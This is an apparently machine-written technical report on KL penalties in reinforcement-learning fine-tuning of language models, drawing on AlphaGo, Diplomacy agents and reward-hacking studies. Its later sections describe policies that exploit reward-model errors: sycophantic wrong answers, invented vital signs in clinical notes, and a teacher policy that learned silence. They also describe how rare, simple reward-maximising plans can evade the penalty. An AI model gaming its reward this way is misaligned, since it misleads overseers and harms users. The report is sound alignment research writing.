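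A low P(a) delays a move's first trial but does not count against the move afterwards. Suppose k is 1, the leading move has a P of 0.5 and an average result of 0.02, and an untried move starts at 0. If the leading move has taken nearly all the simulations, a move with a P of 1 in 10,000 gets its first trial after about 50,000 simulations. If the value network then gives the resulting position a high value, Q(a) rises and more simulations follow that move.

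The human-move network worked better as the source of P than the stronger self-play network did. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training optimizes for a single best one. Human play was therefore useful for choosing which moves to search first, while the value network, trained on self-play, helped evaluate them.

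### The price of move 37 under reverse KL

If AlphaGo had been trained with a reverse-KL penalty toward its human-move network, always playing move 37 in that position would have incurred a penalty of 9.2β by the earlier formula. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the move would have had to raise the chance of winning by more than 9.2β to outweigh that penalty.

The penalty also adds up over a game. Turning an even game into a certain win gains 0.5 in reward, which offsets the penalty on a total divergence of 0.5/β nats.

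| β | Gain in winning chance that repays move 37 | Divergence repaid by turning an even game into a certain win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 92 percentage points | 5 nats |
| 0.01 | 9.2 points | 50 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.92 points | 500 nats |

At β = 0.1, even a certain win would not offset the penalty for one such move. At β = 0.01, it would offset the penalty for five. With AlphaGo's own rewards of 1 and −1, the required gains are half as large, and a win can offset twice as much divergence.

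Move 37 probably gained very little. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, writes that modern programs' evaluations change little around that move and that they rate other moves about equally good. If the move raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, β would have had to be below about 0.0011 for the gain to outweigh the penalty. If it gained nothing, the best policy would have left its probability at 1 in 10,000 at every β. The move shows how search can overcome a low human probability, but losing it would not have mattered much.

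The penalty also depends heavily on the reference. Self-play made move 37 an ordinary candidate for KataGo. According to KataGo's developer, a recent network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. With that network as the reference, the penalty for always playing the move would be 1.4β.

### The penalty hidden in the search

AlphaGo's search does have a KL penalty of its own, though nobody put it there deliberately. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that the share of simulations given to each move approximates the policy π that maximises

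average Q − λ KL(P‖π)

The paper calls this a "reversed" KL, but it is forward KL in this report's terms. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the search relies less on P the longer it runs.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the best policy for this objective makes the value plus the exploration bonus, which is now λP(a)/π(a), equal for every move. Suppose one very rare move is better than all the others, which are equally good, and the best policy gives it half the probability. The others then have a bonus of 2λ, while the rare move has almost none, so its value must be higher by about 2λ. This threshold hardly depends on how rare the move is.

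With k = 1 and 250 legal moves, λ is about 0.01 after 10,000 simulations. On AlphaGo's reward scale, a rare move then needs an advantage of about 1 percentage point in winning chance to get half the probability. Under a reverse-KL penalty of the same weight, the advantage would have to be 4.5 points for a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 11 points for one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion.

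These figures assume that each move's value is already known. Grill and colleagues note that the search tries some moves only after a large number of simulations. Search therefore has a similar sampling limit, but it can run thousands of simulations for a single decision.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network with random weights that supplied both move probabilities and value estimates. The program played against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations for each move. They then trained the network to match the search's move probabilities and predict the winner, and used the improved network to guide the next games.

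The reference in the search was therefore the program's own latest network, which changed with every round of training. Some methods for training language models similarly reset the reference model. A move that the search favoured became more probable under the network, so the next search tried it sooner.

The sampling limit did not stop this process, for two reasons. Every completed game had a winner, so even random play provided a signal, whereas a language model that fails on every attempt at a hard problem gets none. The program also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search during self-play. For a position like the one at move 37, the noise would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000 on average. Most of the noise went to a few moves at a time, so over millions of games each move occasionally got a serious trial.

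After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human moves. That network predicted human play better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard corner sequences and eventually preferred previously unknown variations. Its wins are much stronger evidence than move 37 that better moves lay outside human play, because they are the results of whole games.

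Starting from human games does not necessarily prevent a program from finding those moves. AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but first trained on human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The two programs also differed in other ways, including AlphaGo Master's hand-designed inputs, so the human start may not explain the gap. That start still left AlphaGo Master free to depart far from human play, which a heavy, permanent penalty would have discouraged.

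### When human play makes success easier to find

In some games, a program that begins with random play rarely does anything useful. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a KL penalty for departing from human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) say researchers typically used such penalties to help a program explore and to let it learn from fewer games, rather than to help it cooperate with people. Their brief account doesn't give the direction of AlphaStar's KL or the size of its effect.

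Imitating people can make a program more likely to play well, much as training on easier prompts can make a model more likely to solve a hard problem. If imitation raises the probability of each of the 20 decisions in a good opening from 1 in 100 to one half, the program completes the opening about once in a million games instead of once in 10⁴⁰. A penalty can then keep the program from unlearning these decisions before they have led to a win. The same penalty also discourages unfamiliar strategies, so it helps most while the program is still weaker than the people it imitates.

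### Diplomacy and other people's conventions

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and a player can order units to support another player's attack or defence. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from the moves. Cooperation is almost essential, and a strategy that works well among copies of one program can fail among people with different habits.

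*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a search method for such games. It maximises a player's expected score minus λ KL(π‖τ), where τ is a network trained to imitate human players. This is reverse KL, so as the search continues, its policy π approaches an optimum of the same form as a penalised language model's, with τ as the reference and λ in place of β. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and played substantially better.

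Imitation alone tends to produce a weaker player than the people it copies, so adding some search can make a program both stronger and more humanlike. Jacob and colleagues also tested this in chess, using the forward-KL penalty implicit in tree search. A network trained on players rated around 1900 predicted their moves correctly 53.2% of the time. Adding search with a moderate penalty for departing from the network raised accuracy to 54.3%, but a weak penalty lowered it to 52.4%.

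Bakhtin and colleagues built piKL into self-play training to produce two agents called Diplodocus. Each simulated player in training received a random value of λ, so the agents learned to play among players ranging from closely human to fairly unconstrained. The value was 0.0001 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-Low and 0.01 or 0.1 for Diplodocus-High.

In actual games, both agents used a λ of 0.0001 for their own moves after the first turn, while assuming that everyone's λ could be as high as 0.1. At 0.0001, the penalty for always choosing an action that humans choose with probability 1 in 10,000 is only 0.0009, on a scale where the seven players' scores add up to 1. At 0.1, the penalty is 0.92. The agents could therefore play unusual moves with almost no penalty, but they expected other players to stay close to human habits. However, their search considered at most 30 likely actions per player, so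 it could still miss a very unusual one.

The researchers compared these agents with several others. DORA learned by self-play from random weights. DNVI started from human play and then trained by self-play with no penalty. BRBot learned to play as well as possible against six imitations of human players, with no penalty on its own moves. The table gives average scores among a mixed population of programs and in a tournament where each game had one agent and six people. An average player would score about 14%.

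| Agent | Among programs | Among people | Tournament rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DNVI | 15% | not entered | not entered |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks include only the 43 participants who played at least five games. Each agent played 50 games, and the Diplodocus scores have standard errors of 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly separate it from BRBot in the tournament. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

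The self-play approach used for DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so weak self-play in general does not explain DORA's poor result. Starting from human play was not enough for DNVI to score well, because training without a penalty drew it away from human conventions. AlphaGo Master also drifted away from human play, but in Go that was an advantage.

BRBot did fairly well with no penalty on its own moves, because it trained against human-like players. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from modeling other people accurately. A program can use human play to predict what others will do without acting like them.

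### Which kind of game language resembles

In Go, the rules alone decide whether a move was good, so permanently keeping a program close to human play can stop it from finding strong moves. In Diplomacy, a move's value depends partly on what other people expect, so a program that ignores human play misjudges it. In StarCraft, human play is useful for a separate reason, because a program may not find a winning strategy without it.

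Writing a formal proof is like playing Go, because a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of what people would have written. Explaining and negotiating are more like Diplomacy, because they depend on conventions shared with people. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that agents that learned to communicate only by self-play would almost certainly not end up using English. Even a correct proof may need to follow human conventions if people are to read it.

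The reward from one unusual step can often offset its KL penalty more easily in mathematics than in Go, because a single step can turn certain failure into certain success. But a long solution may need many such steps, and their penalties add up as they do over a game.

Finding better moves is harder for a language model than it was for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero could use the exact rules of Go to simulate any continuation, and its search supplied an improved target for each move. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning for language models, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. Removing the KL penalty from a language model's training therefore does not give it AlphaGo Zero's way of finding better moves.

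The games also had exact rewards, so a strange move that won a game of Go could not have done so by exploiting an error in the reward. Go's example therefore supports moving far from the human reference most strongly for proofs and programs with reliable checkers, and much less where a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model.

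## Whether the same restriction keeps harmful outputs out

The penalty depends only on how rare an output is under the reference model, not on whether it is harmful. When a policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, losing some unfamiliar good answers may be worthwhile if the penalty also removes unfamiliar bad ones. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally probable under the reference, the best policy gives more probability to the one with the higher reward, even when that reward is mistaken.

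### The case for accepting the loss

A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and training tends to find outputs that the reward model overrates. A policy that stays near the reference is less likely to find them.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives some evidence that the KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward model. With an ordinary reward model, policies trained with the penalty did much better than policies trained without it. With a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty.

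Reverse KL also excludes exploits that some other limits would allow. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) compares it with a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities. Under that limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more probable, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. The policy could move 5% of its probability to an exploit that the reference never uses, which any finite limit on reverse KL would prevent.

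### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the best policy as literally a Bayesian posterior. An output with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, and one with a prior of one in a billion becomes likely only if the evidence favours it by a factor of about a billion. On this reading, the restriction is ordinary caution about surprising claims, since a very high score for a text that nobody would write is more likely to be a scoring error than a sign that the text is good.

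This reading assumes that the prior is low for bad outputs and reasonably high for good ones, but a pretrained model's probabilities reflect what people write. Korbak and colleagues themselves start from the fact that language models reproduce the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty of their training text. A proof that nobody has written yet has a low prior even if it is correct.

The strength of the evidence also has to match the reliability of the reward. In training, β sets that strength equally for every output, so a score for a bizarre text counts as much as a score for an ordinary one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings like β. They also note that reward models are only proxies for what people want, and that human raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time in two well-known studies. Resetting the reference model fits poorly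 with the Bayesian view, because each round applies the same evidence again.

Evidence can also be zero, as in the rule Korbak and colleagues describe for a chatbot that must never curse. The rule removes every text containing a curse and leaves the others in their original proportions, whereas a finite reward can only make texts with curses rarer. It excludes outputs by their content rather than rarity, but it needs a program that can recognise the harm.

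### Rare mistakes that training makes common

Under the odds formula, any rare output that the reward favours becomes more likely, whether or not the reward is right. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with trivia questions in which the user first states a wrong belief. They allowed the model only two answers, the correct one and the user's, so they could compute the best policy exactly. The starting model agreed with the user's mistake 3.1% of the time. Their automated judge rewarded agreement, and with a penalty weight of 0.25 the best policy gave the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. If all the questions were alike, a reward only about 0.7 higher for the wrong answer would produce this result.

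In their other experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. They revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the starting model and then trained with DPO. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%.

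The revision failed because the sampling limit also affects the people who check a judge. A sample of eight notes from the starting model has about a 12% chance of including one with three or more invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues then drew the eight notes from a model already trained against the flawed judge instead, giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. With those notes, the share of heavily fabricated notes fell to 1.0%. Another language model, not a doctor, identified the fabrications.

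### Very high measured reward at very low divergence

The errors in these examples were modest. But if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high measured reward while its divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim for it.

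If the measured reward is true usefulness plus an error, the error is heavy-tailed when the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose this probability under the reference model is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so the average error is 1.5. Now suppose fine-tuning raises the total probability of outputs with errors above some high threshold t from 1/t³ to a small share p, without changing the relative probabilities of outputs on either side of the threshold. Errors above t average 1.5t, so they contribute 1.5pt to the average reward. The divergence from the reference is approximately p ln(pt³).

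The reward is proportional to t, but the divergence contains only ln(t). If p = 1/√t, then as t increases, the added reward of 1.5√t grows without limit, while the divergence of about 2.5 ln(t)/√t falls to zero.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of errors above t | Policy's share p | Average error | Divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 16 | 1.06 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 |
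| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

In the last row, the policy follows the reference in 9,999 out of 10,000 outputs. If true usefulness lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by only about 0.0001, yet the average error is 10,000 times what it was. This is possible because the penalty for occasionally producing rare outputs is small. The reward keeps growing while the penalty shrinks, so the objective has no maximum at any β, and raising β does not help.

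The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others. The sampling limit offers some protection, since no run would sample outputs with a combined probability of 10⁻²⁴ by chance. But training might reach these outputs gradually if moderately overrated outputs lead to more heavily overrated ones. An all-or-nothing reward provides no such intermediate steps.

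A bounded reward avoids the problem. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy can't raise its average by 0.5 without shifting at least half of its probability to different outputs. But capping a reward carries a risk when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose capped reward would not reflect the size of very large gains and losses.

### When light tails restore the protection

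If the errors have light tails, a small divergence permits only a small rise in the average error. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by m requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats. The 0.0045 nats in the last row of the table would allow a rise of at most about 0.09, instead of 15,000.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimisation keeps improving true usefulness if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit. If both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.1, the measured reward therefore rises by 20, and half of that increase is true usefulness.

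Independence between the reward's errors and true quality matters as much as light tails. Kwa and colleagues consider a reward that is accurate for very good and very bad outputs but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for middling outputs (quality between −1 and 1). The highest scores then go mostly to overrated middling outputs. Strong optimisation selects these, so true quality stays at about 1 or below, even though the errors have light tails and average zero.

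Other papers also find that the tails matter. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the shape of the error's tail determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives a case in which a heavy-tailed error drives the true goal to zero.

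Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse errors elsewhere.

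These models do not seem to meet the theorem's main condition. Yet overoptimisation happens in practice, and Kwa and colleagues attribute it to errors that depend on usefulness. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human preferences has worked.

### A penalty that closes the loophole for good outputs too

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the theorem in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) by making a reward heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which exaggerates extreme scores without changing their order. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising with divergence, but the score from the stronger reward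 model rose and then collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large ratios between the policy and the reference. For order 2 it is

ln Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and levelled off. A similar contrast appeared when a policy was trained to exploit weaknesses in an unmodified reward model. Both experiments measured quality with other reward models, so they do not show that people would prefer the results.

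The policy in the last row of the table above has a KL divergence of 0.0045 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 36.8 nats. Similarly, using a good solution with c = 10⁻¹⁰ in 1% of outputs adds 0.17 nats of KL divergence but 13.8 nats of Rényi divergence. The Rényi penalty is better at stopping rare exploits because it penalises all rare behaviour more heavily, including good solutions.

### A reference that cannot rule out what people never do

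The protection also depends on the reference giving low probability to actions that people would avoid. A pretrained model only imitates people, so staying close to it does not guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a person never takes a harmful action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is very close by this measure. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the person is infinite because it gives positive probability to an action the person never takes.

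Cohen and colleagues argue that a better imitator would not fix this. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computer program that could have produced the person's past behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the record, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and then maximises reward. Both fit the past record equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer program some probability, which halves with each extra bit of length.

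If the event and the plan together take 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a million. Following the plan then adds about 13.9 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator. Nearly all of this is added at the start, because once the new behaviour has begun, the imitator gives a high probability to its continuing. More training data helps very little, since new situations that are simple to describe keep arising. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

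The argument assumes an imitator that no computer could run, and the actual number of extra bits could be far larger than 20. It also assumes that the harmful plan is simple. Cohen and colleagues find this plausible for plans that earn nearly the maximum reward, since "maximise this reward" is a short description.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. The model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student, and they trained a policy to write the teacher's lines. The reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. They built a network that could not exceed a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, instead of using a fixed β.

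The policy learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy used much of it on the first few empty turns. After that, silence was the natural continuation and used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teacher 85% of the time over the 10-nat policy and 89% of the time over the 20-nat policy.

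A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if its reference probability is at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like the student's. If they are right, the imitator overestimated how often people do this, and training exploited the overestimate. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long output is safe.

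The experiment confirms that a policy can incur only a small KL penalty when it switches to a simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not confirm the more worrying claim that reward-maximising plans incur a small penalty because they are simple, since silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward. Silence is also not dangerous, though it is rude. The results come from one model, one task and six runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh run in which the model had learned little.

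### Caution that does not depend on a fixed reference

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action the person would never take has a reference probability of zero, and the infinite penalty excludes it. If the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

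If the base model were an imitator that gave zero probability to any action the person it imitates would never take, the support restriction would block harmful actions that the person would never take. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator at scale, and it would also exclude every good action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

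Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the KL penalty. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a very large loss. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans, which offer little gain and risk disaster. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low, and also at random times that become less frequent. They prove that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor or better, and that its own reward-seeking never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has. Like the ideal imitator, this agent is a mathematical construction that no computer can run exactly. It too treats novelty as a sign of danger, although it can learn new strategies from its mentors.

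A more practical approach is to keep training where the reward is accurate, without distrusting outputs just because they are rare. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers the policy towards solutions where small changes in its weights have little effect, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty for both human preferences and mathematics.

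### Familiar harms and unfamiliar solutions

The penalty works best against exploits that are improbable under the reference model. The strings of exclamation marks that fooled Ziegler and colleagues' classifier were very improbable, so a moderate β was enough to keep them out. The penalty is less effective against flattery, confident falsehoods and invented details, because people write them often and pretrained models reproduce them.

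This example compares two prompts under the same penalty. On the first prompt, the reference model gives a flattering false answer 3% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer 0.2 too high. On the second, a new proof has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and receives a reward of 1, while every other answer receives 0.

| Penalty weight β | Flattering answer | New proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
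| 0.1 | 19% | 0.0002% |
| 0.0434 | 76% | 50% |
| 0.01 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

No value of β makes the proof common while keeping the flattery rare. As β falls, the flattery reaches even odds at 0.058, before the proof does at 0.043. If the reward model overrated the flattery by only 0.1, the proof would reach even odds first, and at β = 0.0434 the flattery would appear 24% of the time. Reducing the reward model's error can therefore let the proof become common first, which adjusting β cannot do.

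Some harmful outputs are as improbable as the proof, and a heavy penalty would exclude those too. If Cohen and colleagues are right, a simple harmful plan may still incur a smaller penalty than a long proof, because the plan needs one unlikely switch while the proof may need many unlikely steps. A good idea that is simple to describe would incur an equally small penalty, so the difference comes from simplicity and familiarity rather than harm.
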